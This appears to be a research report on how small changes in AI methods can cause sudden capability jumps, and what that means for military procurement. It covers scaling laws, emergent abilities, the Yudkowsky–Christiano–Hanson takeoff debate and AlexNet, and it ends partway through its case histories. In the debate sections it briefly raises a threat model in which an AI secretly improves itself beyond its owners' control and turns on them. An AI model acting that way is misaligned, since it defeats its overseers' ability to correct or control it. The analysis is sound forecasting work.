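# Abrupt capability jumps from small changes in AI methods, and what they mean for military planning and procurement

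## What counts as a capability jump and a small change of method

Some of the largest and most sudden gains in artificial intelligence (AI) followed changes of method that looked modest at the time. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On mathematics and science exams, o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. OpenAI had added a new stage of training to a familiar kind of model. This did not take much more computing power, according to *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI.

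How can a small change in AI methods produce a large gain in capability, how often does this happen, and can anyone predict it? These questions matter most to people who must commit money years ahead, and armed forces are the clearest example. Their lead time, the time between deciding to buy a military system and units using it, may be long enough for a new method to replace the one the buyers had in mind. The answers depend on what counts as a jump and what counts as a small change, and people use both terms loosely.

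### How developers train, run and score a model

Most current AI systems use a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight. During training, software gives the network an example, compares its output with the correct one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose attention mechanism draws more on the parts of the input that are relevant to the piece being processed.

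Pre-training, the stage that gives a model its broad knowledge, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Reasoning training, the new stage in o1, is reinforcement learning in which a language model works through a problem in written steps and is rewarded if its final answer is correct.

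Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and the largest training runs have probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> of them. Test-time compute is the compute a model uses while it answers, so writing ten pages of working before an answer takes more of it than writing one line. The harness is the software around the model that manages its context (the text it has to work from), its tools and its repeated attempts.

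Developers track training by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. For a single word, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. It is about 0.69 if that probability was one in two and 2.30 if it was one in ten. Training loss is the average over the training text. To compare models, researchers prefer validation loss, the average over text held back from training. Loss is a poor guide to what a model is good for, so they also use benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

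Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula for that regularity. A common form is

L(C) = E + A × C<sup>−α</sup>

where C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. With α at 0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the removable loss, and the next tenfold increase removes a fifth of what remains. Progress by compute alone therefore gets steadily more expensive.

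Adding compute moves a developer along this curve, while a better method, meaning a better way to build, train or run an AI system, shifts the whole curve. Better training data can also shift the curve, and it needs a separate name because it is easily confused with a better method. In a newsletter essay on software progress, Epoch AI argues that better data may explain most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. One of its examples is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, which had to be built first. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities for 3 percent of the training compute.

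### Three meanings of "abrupt"

A capability jump is a gain on a stated measure that is large against the earlier rate of progress on that measure. For example, a yearly score might run 50, 52, 54, 64, 66, 68, jumping 10 points once and then returning to its old pace of 2 points a year. Another might run 50, 52, 54, 59, 64, 69. Its largest step is only 5 points, but its growth rate has changed for good, and by the sixth reading it is ahead of the first. A planner who keeps projecting the old trend will be wrong by a fixed amount after a one-off jump, but by a growing amount each year after a change in the growth rate.

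AI has recently shown both patterns at once. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, according to its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures. On three of them, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off step between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

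AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes how the research group measured jumps in many technologies, has a sensible rule that it takes two fast data points in a row to establish a faster trend. So on the day of a release, nobody can know whether it is a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

A capability jump can also be called "abrupt" when steady progress crosses a threshold of usefulness. Suppose a program that sorts photographs makes mistakes on 8 percent of them, then 7, 6, 5 and 4 percent in successive years, and that its users must check every picture by hand unless the error rate is 5 percent or less. The error rate falls by the same amount each year, yet the program goes from useless to useful in the fourth year. The timing of that change depends on the users' work as much as on the program.

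Whether an improvement looks like a jump also depends on how narrow the measure is and who is looking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers. Language models improved sharply at this once people prompted them to work step by step, while general performance was rising steadily. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows o1's accuracy rising smoothly with more reasoning training and more computing time per answer. Outsiders saw a jump because they saw only the finished model, a single point on that curve.

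### What makes a change small

People call a change small because it has few new parts, because it costs little, or because hardly anyone noticed it when it came out. A change can be small in one of these senses and not the others. Multi-query attention, a modification of the transformer that reduces the memory it needs, dates from 2019. The first tests used mostly small models, where memory was not scarce, so its value was not apparent, but it became an important part of many large models as models grew (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). The early neglect is good evidence about people's foresight, but it is not a property of the method.

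A change of method that needs little extra training can still greatly increase the compute needed to run a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that developers apply after pre-training and found that the extra training typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Prompting a model to reason step by step required no training but used about ten times as much compute per answer. A method in which a second model grades a hundred candidate answers and submits the best took about 0.05 percent of the training compute but used 200 times as much compute to run. These figures exclude the researchers' labour, so a technique that needed little compute may still have taken a long time to develop.

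In this report, a method change is small if it reuses most of the existing system and requires few additional resources, however large the resulting gain in capability. If a large gain were enough to make a change large, no small change could ever produce one. By this definition, o1 is a borderline case because it added few new parts and little training compute but used much more compute at test time.

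### Why a higher score does not establish displacement

Displacement happens when a new method beats an old one at equal cost on the tasks that matter, so that users stop choosing the old one. Published scores rarely show whether this has happened, because they seldom compare methods at equal cost. For example, *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on visual puzzles, reports that an early version of OpenAI's o1 solved 21.2 percent of the public puzzles, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model without reasoning training, solved 21 percent. The o1 run over 400 puzzles took 70 hours, against 30 minutes for Claude.

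The old method can also use extra compute. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle, checked them automatically against the worked examples, and reached 43 percent, about twice the score of the early o1. ARC Prize concludes that once test-time compute varies, no single score is objective and comparisons must include efficiency. That seems right, and it also applies to harnesses, because an old model with an elaborate harness may beat a new model without one.

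A system that can do a task may not do it reliably. In 2025 evaluations cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best systems completed half of the software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but reached an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Newer systems have raised both figures, but the gap between them still matters to a buyer who needs a system to succeed more than half the time. Hardware can also block displacement, since a method that needs a data centre is of little use aboard a small drone that must work without a radio link.

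Many models have probably trained on questions that appear in benchmarks, which inflates their scores. Some methods also work best where suitable training data exist. Reasoning training, for example, needs problems whose answers a program can check, which are abundant in mathematics but not in creative writing. A new method can therefore replace an older one for some tasks but not others. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement from reasoning models on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, and OpenAI reported that human judges did not prefer the early version of o1 to GPT-4o on some language tasks.

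### Two yardsticks for the size of a gain

A discontinuity is a capability jump measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure rose 2 points a year and then gains 10 in one step, it has made five years' progress. AI Impacts subtracts the time that actually passed, so if the step came one year after the last reading, the discontinuity is four years. This keeps a long pause followed by a catch-up from counting as a jump. In its survey of past technologies, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts counts only discontinuities of ten years or more, calls those of at least a hundred years "large", and reserves "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend.

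Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress is useful to planners because they can compare it with a lead time. But the number of years depends heavily on the trend fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The same leap also equals fewer years in a fast-moving field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses data to 2025 in which the length of software task that AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months. Ten years at that pace is about seventeen doublings, or more than a hundred-thousandfold increase, so a ten-year threshold that is reasonable for ships and bridges would exclude almost anything that could happen in AI.

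The other measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to grow to match the new method's performance. If the old method needs 10 units of compute to reach some level of performance and the new one needs 2, the gain is 5. To calculate it, Davidson and colleagues measure how a model trained with compute C performs with the new technique, estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need for the same performance, and divide C′ by C. Developers have recently raised the training compute of the most compute-intensive models about fivefold a year, so a gain of 5 equals roughly one year of that growth.

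A method change is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain varies with the compute used. The gain usually grows with compute. Suppose that at a larger scale the old method needs 1,000 units and the new one needs 50, so the gain at that scale is 20. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If the gain grows with compute, a laboratory that tests the change only on small models will underestimate it.

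The gain also varies greatly with the task. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned from human examples and preferences, had a compute-equivalent gain above 3,900 at following instructions, but it had none on many other language benchmarks. Very large values are hypothetical because, as Epoch AI notes, not enough text exists for the training runs they imply. Some changes are also hard to measure this way. The web essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the ability to handle several kinds of input, such as pictures as well as text, as "not really quantifiable" as efficiency.

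### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show that a mechanism could turn a small change into a large gain, and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Case histories record the sequence of events and what people expected at the time, but historians of technology write about the changes that worked, so their cases cannot be used to estimate how often such changes succeed.

The best evidence of cause and effect comes from controlled experiments, especially ablations, in which researchers remove or revert one component to measure what it contributed. Epoch AI regards experiments as the best way to improve the present evidence. But few researchers can afford to train a large model twice, so most test small ones and extrapolate, which is risky if the most important changes depend on scale. Statistical studies of models that companies have already released avoid this problem,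 but training compute is often secret, and data and method change together. In the estimates Epoch AI collected, software reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 300 a year, including error bars.

Long-run records of many technologies help estimate how often jumps happen. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its counts are a loose upper limit for technology in general. Forecasts recorded beforehand are the only fair test of whether anyone expected a jump, because almost everything looks foreseeable afterwards. The experience of armed forces provides the least evidence, and some of it is secret, but it is the only source that shows whether a gain on a benchmark improves a military unit's performance, and how long that takes.

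## Theory: how a small change can produce a large gain

At least five mechanisms can turn a small change in method into a capability jump. They rest on different assumptions and lead to different predictions for the years after the jump, which are what a planner most needs to know.

### A missing part

Suppose a system has four components and completes a task only if all four work. Three of them work 90 percent of the time and the fourth only 10 percent, so the system succeeds in about 7 percent of its attempts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). Improving the fourth component to 90 percent raises the success rate to about 66 percent. Improving each of the other three to 95 percent instead would add little more than 1 percentage point.

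The repair produces a large gain because the other parts already worked well and the bad one was limiting the whole system. Fixing a component that works a tenth of the time can multiply performance by ten at most, and the gain is hard to repeat because no remaining part is as weak. A jump of this kind should therefore happen once, after which progress returns to its old pace or a slower one.

This reasoning holds only if the components' effects multiply. If a strong component can make up for a weak one, as a bigger network sometimes makes up for poor training, the weak one does less harm and fixing it yields a smaller gain. The reasoning also holds only if nobody has already made the fix. In a written debate about the pace of AI progress, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), both AI safety researchers, considered a system that starts working only after somebody tells its builders about batch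 normalization, a way of keeping the signals inside a network at a steady size. Christiano accepted that this happens to individual projects all the time, but doubted that it happens to the best system in a field, because its builders would already have made the easy improvements.

### A steeper scaling law

A method can also change how fast performance improves with compute. Suppose the removable part of the loss is aC<sup>−α</sup> for the old method and bC<sup>−β</sup> for the new one, with β larger than α, and that both methods have the same floor E. Since the gain f(C) lets the new method match the old one with compute C/f(C), setting the two losses equal gives

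b × (C/f(C))<sup>−β</sup> = a × C<sup>−α</sup>

and solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (a/b)<sup>1/β</sup> × C<sup>1−α/β</sup>

With α at 0.06 and β at 0.09, the exponent on C is one third, so the gain grows tenfold for every thousandfold rise in compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured a difference in exponents between the transformer and the LSTM, the older design that it replaced in language models. If the two curves happen to cross at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the gain develops like this:

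| Compute (FLOP) | Gain f(C) | New method's removable loss at equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.1 | 23 percent higher |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 1 | the same |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 10 | 19 percent lower |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 100 | 34 percent lower |

A researcher who compared the two methods at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP would sensibly reject the new one. Experiments at several scales could reveal its steeper slope, but they would show only roughly where the curves cross. The crossing point is (b/a)<sup>1/(β−α)</sup>, and with exponents only 0.03 apart, a 7 percent error in b/a moves the estimate by a factor of ten.

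Published gains also need careful reading, because they may use a different baseline. The function f(C) starts from the old method's compute, whereas the measure that Davidson and colleagues use starts from the new method's. For the same two curves, the gain grows tenfold with every thousandfold rise in the old method's compute, but about 32-fold with every thousandfold rise in the new method's.

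A steeper scaling law produces a jump only when a developer switches to the new method late. A developer who switched at the crossing point would see no sudden improvement, only faster progress from then on. A developer who kept the old method up to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before switching would get a hundredfold gain at once, and the gain would keep growing with each larger model. This case is the hardest to plan for, because the jump and the faster trend arrive together.

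The formula also holds only if the exponents of both curves stay constant far beyond the scales anyone has tested. If the new method has a lower floor as well as a steeper slope, then beyond some point the old method can't match it with any amount of compute, and the gain has no finite value.

### Long chains of steps

Many tasks consist of steps that must all go right. A system that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes a task of n steps with probability p<sup>n</sup>. Raising p from 95 to 99 percent increases the completion rate on a 50-step task from about 8 percent to about 61 percent.

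Whether a user notices depends on how long the user's tasks are. On a 5-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate from 77 to 95 percent, a welcome but unsurprising gain. On a 500-step task, it raises the rate from practically zero to less than 1 percent, so the user may notice no change.

In this example, the length of task that a system completes half the time rises from about 14 steps to 69, because that length is roughly proportional to one divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate to half a percent would double the length to about 138 steps. If developers keep cutting the error rate by the same proportion each year, the length grows exponentially. Longer tasks then become feasible one after another, and each advance looks like a separate breakthrough to the people who do that kind of work.

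Independence is a strong assumption, and the available figures suggest it does not hold exactly. If errors occurred independently at a constant rate, the task length at which a system succeeds 50 percent of the time would be about three times the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, however good the system. In the 2025 evaluations that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, the ratio was closer to five. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a system almost always fails some and rarely fails others.

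Real systems can also detect their mistakes. A system that gets 95 percent of steps right and corrects half of its errors has an effective accuracy of 97.5 percent per step, which raises success on the 50-step task from 8 to 28 percent. Adding a way to check work may therefore be one of the easiest ways to produce a large gain, at least where checking the work is simpler than doing it.

### Overtaking

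Suppose an established method scores 100 and improves by 5 percent a year, while a new method scores 20 and improves by 50 percent a year. The new method overtakes the established one after about four and a half years. The two are equal at that point, so the best available performance does not jump, but its growth rate rises from 5 percent a year to 50.

Here too, delay produces a jump. A user who watches only the established method, and switches two years after its rival overtakes it, sees performance double in a day. Christiano made a similar point in his debate with Yudkowsky. He agreed that a rival that improves faster can bring "giant wins", and said the size of the leap depends on whether people adopt it early, while it is still slightly worse, or late. He expected them to adopt it early.

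A new technology may have to meet a minimum standard before anyone can use it, so people cannot always adopt it early. By the time it meets that standard, it may be far ahead in some other respect, as aircraft and later missiles were in speed once they had the range for long distances. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough in every situation to be legal. AI Impacts replies that a new technology usually helps people before it replaces them, so its strengths come into use gradually. It grants that this is not true of some strengths. For example, a human driver cannot benefit from a computer's quick reactions if the computer cannot drive safely.

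### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of some resource, such as compute, that existing methods cannot use. If chips are plentiful but the current method stops improving after a certain amount of training, most of the chips add nothing to capability. A method that keeps improving with more training can then use all of them at once.

The stock may also be knowledge inside a trained model. If a model solves a hard problem in 2 percent of its attempts, it has about an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Adding a program that reliably recognises correct solutions then raises the system's success rate from 2 to about 87 percent, although the model has learned nothing. This gain depends on a reliable checker, which hardly exists for judgements about, say, an enemy's intentions.

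If a new method exploits an overhang, its first gain should be large, but later progress should be only as fast as people can add to the stock the method draws on. Its early results are therefore a poor guide to how fast it will improve later.

It is hard to explain why anyone would have left the stock unused. AI Impacts points out that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it, so a sudden gain from hardware needs some other sudden change to make the hardware useful. That change could be a new method or a new policy. Christiano thought a very fast acceleration likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research for a time, and then one day began to.

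Software's ease of copying makes an existing jump larger but does not create one. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) includes easy copying among the reasons some observers expect a leap in AI, since nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm. But as AI Impacts observes, a new audio player can reach millions of computers quickly and still be only slightly better than the one it replaces on each of them.

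### Yudkowsky's case for sudden insight

The mechanisms show that jumps are possible, but people disagree much more about whether to expect them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued about this since 2008, first with the economist Robin Hanson and later with Christiano. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson began from the view that AI would transform the world gradually, much as the Industrial Revolution did. The three are mainly interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, and in whether it might improve itself beyond anyone's control. But much of their argument applies equally well to more ordinary changes of method.

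Yudkowsky's central claim is that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have 95 percent of the ability, let alone 95 percent of the effect on the world. He told Christiano that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, added little to existing AI technology yet broke the trend in Go. Historians can always find a forerunner, such as the reactor that could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before the first one did.

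A small change can determine whether a chain reaction dies out or keeps growing. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, a single neutron leads to about a thousand in total before the reaction dies out. If each produces 1.001, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. Yudkowsky expects a similar threshold when AI systems become able to improve AI systems. This is a sound account of feedback, but it applies only where the output feeds back into the process. It does not apply to a program that reads radar images, for example, because a better version does not build its own successor.

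Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is human evolution. Chimpanzees' brains have nearly the same design as ours, yet chimpanzees have developed none of our technology. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he argues that a fairly small change in design must have opened up a very wide range of abilities. In another conversation, Yudkowsky, Christiano and the researcher Ajeya Cotra discussed why this happened to the ancestors of humans and not to elephants, whose brains weigh three or four times as much as ours. Yudkowsky argued that our ancestors' brains had a better design and so gained more from each added neuron, which resembles a steeper scaling law.

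Christiano replied that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, not for building reactors. Progress on survival and reproduction may have been quite smooth, while abilities that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly. AI developers, by contrast, aim directly at usefulness. He also suspected that most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans comes from brain size. He said that brains had been growing unusually fast in both birds and primates long before humans appeared, so any decisive change in their design would have come much earlier.

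This reply weakens the analogy but does not refute it. Evolution still shows that a small change of design can make additional size far more valuable. According to a comment in the online discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, simple and powerful changes probably existed, and the open question is whether human researchers would fail to find them. The chimpanzee case cannot settle that question because evolution does not deliberately search for improvements.

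A related argument is that intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm, which somebody could discover in a single step. AI Impacts finds this argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. It would change its view if someone showed that very simple inventions tend to cause large discontinuities.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) found new support for his position in AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, without records of human games. On Hanson's view, a leading AI system should need many components developed by firms across the market, but Yudkowsky observed that AlphaGo Zero was much simpler. He attributed DeepMind's lead to Google's specialised chips, rare expertise in using existing ideas, or both. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes AlphaGo Zero mixed evidence that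 a small change in method can produce a large gain, because specialised chips add compute rather than change the method.

The main weakness of Yudkowsky's position is that it rules out so little. Asked about Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI released in 2021, he said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano objected that someone who claims events have proved him right should state his predictions beforehand. Yudkowsky did concede that progress from 2015 to 2020 had been more sudden, and had come from simpler methods, than he had predicted. That counts against his forecasts but supports the general direction of his argument.

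### Christiano's case that a worse version comes first

Christiano expects almost every powerful system to follow a slightly weaker one that people were already using. Part of his reasoning is commercial. If somebody can raise the money to train an enormously powerful system, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on one that was merely very profitable. More valuable goals also attract more people, which narrows the gaps between competitors.

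He allows for large jumps in areas where few people have tried. Before AlphaGo, an individual programmer could set the standard in computer Go, and then DeepMind put a large team on the problem. He also notes that inventions tend to work poorly at first. The Wright brothers' aircraft needed much improvement before it mattered, and by then aviation was becoming an industry with many competitors. He thought that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was already following this pattern, and that the effect of each individual change was shrinking.

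He tested this view on Go, first estimating that AlphaGo's successor was about five years ahead of the trend. He then calculated its lead in Elo points, a rating that rises as a player beats stronger opponents. The new program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, so it had made 16 years' progress in roughly five. After allowing for extra hardware and for a rating method that exaggerates differences between top programs, he settled on about ten years ahead, which he conceded was "a lot bigger than 5". That is just enough to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' usual standard.

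Yudkowsky distrusted such calculations on principle. He and Christiano had first discussed the gap in "stones", the handicap that a stronger Go player gives a weaker one, and he worried that people can always find a unit in hindsight that makes progress look smooth. The same worry applies to the exception for neglected fields. In 1903 few people were working on powered aeroplanes, but many were working on flight, including balloons and airships, so someone who defines the field afterwards can make it look neglected. Christiano's rule is useful for forecasting only if someone decides in advance which fields are crowded.

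Christiano and Yudkowsky both accept that a system able to improve itself drastically in two hours would follow one that needed two years. They disagree about the gap between the two systems' arrivals. Christiano expects it to be years, while Yudkowsky sees no reason why it could not be very short. This is the part of their dispute that matters most for procurement, because a weaker forerunner is a useful warning only if it comes early enough for the buyer to change an order.

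AI Impacts also gives an economic reason to expect smooth progress in whatever people value. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so bullet speed would jump without a similar jump in value for money. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since explosive power per unit of weight jumped but cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump with it.

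This argument assumes that people know where the threshold is and how to get closer to it by spending more. They can do that with compute, but not with an idea that nobody has had yet or whose value goes unrecognised, as happened with multi-query attention. An armed force may also care more about whether an adversary has crossed a technical threshold than about what the adversary paid.

### Hanson's case for many small pieces

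Drawing on research on innovation in general, Hanson writes in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, and that computer science has so far followed this pattern. He accepts nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions. He argues that a single striking success such as AlphaGo Zero should barely change estimates of how often large jumps occur, just as one large earthquake should barely change estimates of how often large earthquakes occur, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

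Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. In most fields of research, citations follow nearly the same distribution once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If AI advanced in bigger lumps than other fields, a few AI papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson expected that they would not. He later noticed a possible flaw in the test, though he thought it unlikely. Citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field and not on the size of its advance, in which case every field would look alike however lumpy its progress.

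A deeper problem with counting innovations is that performance can jump even when innovation consists of many small pieces, provided the pieces multiply and the last one arrives late. A reader commenting on Hanson's post pointed out that many small improvements led up to the first atomic bomb. None of them alone added to the yield of any weapon, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Hanson's evidence therefore counts strongly against a lone genius who supplies everything, but much less strongly against a sudden gain when somebody combines existing ideas.

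Hanson has made concessions too. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of whose predictions did better, by 2011 he had partly conceded the argument over Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In *How Different AGI Software*, he writes that the chance of one small team racing ahead of everyone "isn't zero" and asks for a formal dataset of software projects that would show whether AI gains are unusually lumpy. His estimate in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) is well under 1 percent, but it covers an entire scenario in which an AI system secretly improves itself and turns on its owners. The figure is so low because the scenario requires several unlikely conditions, and a very lumpy advance is only one of them, so it does not estimate how often a new method produces a jump.

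Of the three, Christiano's view is the most useful to a planner because he says where jumps should be common (in neglected areas) and where they should be rare. His view fits best where many well-funded groups measure the same thing and can copy one another. Military applications often meet neither condition. Few groups may be working on a particular sensor or weapon, and they may keep their results secret, so a jump there would be less surprising than a jump in general-purpose language models.

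### Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

Language models seemed to provide direct evidence of thresholds. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. One of the paper's examples was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP of training compute.

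These abilities came from larger scale, not new methods, but a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 can move a model past the same threshold as ten times the compute would. Some methods also help only above a certain scale. Wei and colleagues reported that prompting a model to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP or more.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from the scoring rule, which makes steady improvement look sudden. Their explanation again relies on a chain of steps. Suppose an answer has 20 symbols and earns a mark only if all 20 are right. As accuracy per symbol rises from 80 to 90, 95 and 98 percent, the share of fully correct answers rises from about 1 percent to 12, 36 and 67 percent.

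The paper "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, and the sharp rise became smooth. It used larger tests, because a model that gets one question in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. In a large public collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities showed up under just two scoring rules, one for exact matches and one for multiple-choice questions. The paper also produced "emergent" abilities on purpose in networks that process images, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

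Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility and noted that the loss on some tasks improved smoothly while the scores stayed flat. So the disagreement between the two papers is less about the data than about what counts as an ability.

Later work suggests that the scoring rule may not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their pre-training loss instead of their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a particular value, and smoother scoring rules did not remove the threshold. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) found a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests. The score depends on the probability the model assigns to the right answer compared with the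 particular wrong answers on offer, and the probabilities of those wrong answers are hard to predict from the overall loss.

Researchers can sometimes predict a threshold shortly before models reach it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would. In some cases, they could then predict whether the ability would emerge without that extra training in models trained with up to four times as much compute. At the recent rate of growth in training compute, that gives less than a year's notice.

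The threshold matters to users even when the underlying improvement is smooth. A supply clerk who asks a program for a 20-character part number gets the wrong part if a single character is wrong. The share of correct characters is still worth recording, because it rises long before the program becomes useful and so gives the best indication of when it will.

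## Case histories: image recognition, games and protein structure

Four cases show these mechanisms in practice, usually several at once. In image recognition, Go, chess and protein science, a new method beat an established one on a public test, and the developers published enough detail to partly separate the effects of the new ideas from those of extra compute and data.

### AlexNet and the 2012 ImageNet contest

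From 2010, the annual ImageNet contest gave research teams about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and tested their programs on new photographs. A program could offer five labels for each photograph, and the contest counted an error if none was right.

The leading programs worked in stages. A hand-designed formula, usually SIFT, described the edges around many points in the photograph. A second procedure combined these descriptions into one long list of numbers, such as a Fisher vector, which records how the photograph's patches differ from typical patches. Only the last stage, a simple classifier, learned from the labels. If the early stages discarded a detail that distinguished two breeds of dog, training the classifier could not recover it.

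The 2012 winner, AlexNet, learned all its stages from labelled images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. A filter gives a high output wherever the picture matches its pattern. The first layer's filters cover 11 by 11 pixels and learn to respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges and eventually to whole objects. Each filter is reused at every position, so the network needs far fewer weights than one that connects every unit to every pixel.

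Little of this was new. Researchers had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits by 1990, and others had already run them on graphics chips (GPUs) made for video games. Two more recent tricks made a large network trainable. The first was the rectified linear unit, a simpler unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of older units levelled off at high and low inputs, which slowed learning. In a test on small pictures, a network of the new units reached the same training error six times faster than a network of the older ones. The second trick, dropout, switches off a random half of the units in the largest layers at each training step. No unit can then rely on particular others, so the network is less able to memorise its training pictures.

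The clearest measure of the gain comes from the 2010 contest's test photographs, which Krizhevsky and colleagues also used. The 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2 percent, and the best result published before AlexNet was 25.7 percent. AlexNet's was 17.0 percent. In the 2012 contest itself, AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 percent and the runner-up's was 26.2 percent. A single network trained only on the contest's photographs would have had an error rate of 18.2 percent. Averaging five such networks lowered it to 16.4 percent, and adding two more that had also trained on a larger collection of 15 million photographs lowered it to 15.3 percent. So a single network trained only on the contest's photographs accounted for about three quarters of the winning margin.

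It is harder to say which part of that network produced the improvement. The team measured three of its refinements separately. Spreading a larger network over two chips reduced the error by 1.2 points, making neighbouring filters compete reduced it by 1.2, and changing how the network summarises nearby outputs reduced it by 0.3. Together these account for less than a third of the improvement on the 2010 photographs. Most of the rest probably came from learning many layers of features at once. Removing any one of the middle layers raised the error by about 2 points on a stricter measure that allows a single guess.

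Training AlexNet was cheap, taking five to six days on two gaming GPUs. But Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that large convolutional networks had until then been too expensive to apply to high-resolution pictures, and that millions of labelled photographs had only recently become available. AlexNet therefore looks like a case of overhang, in which the chips and photographs were available but the then-leading method could not make full use of them.

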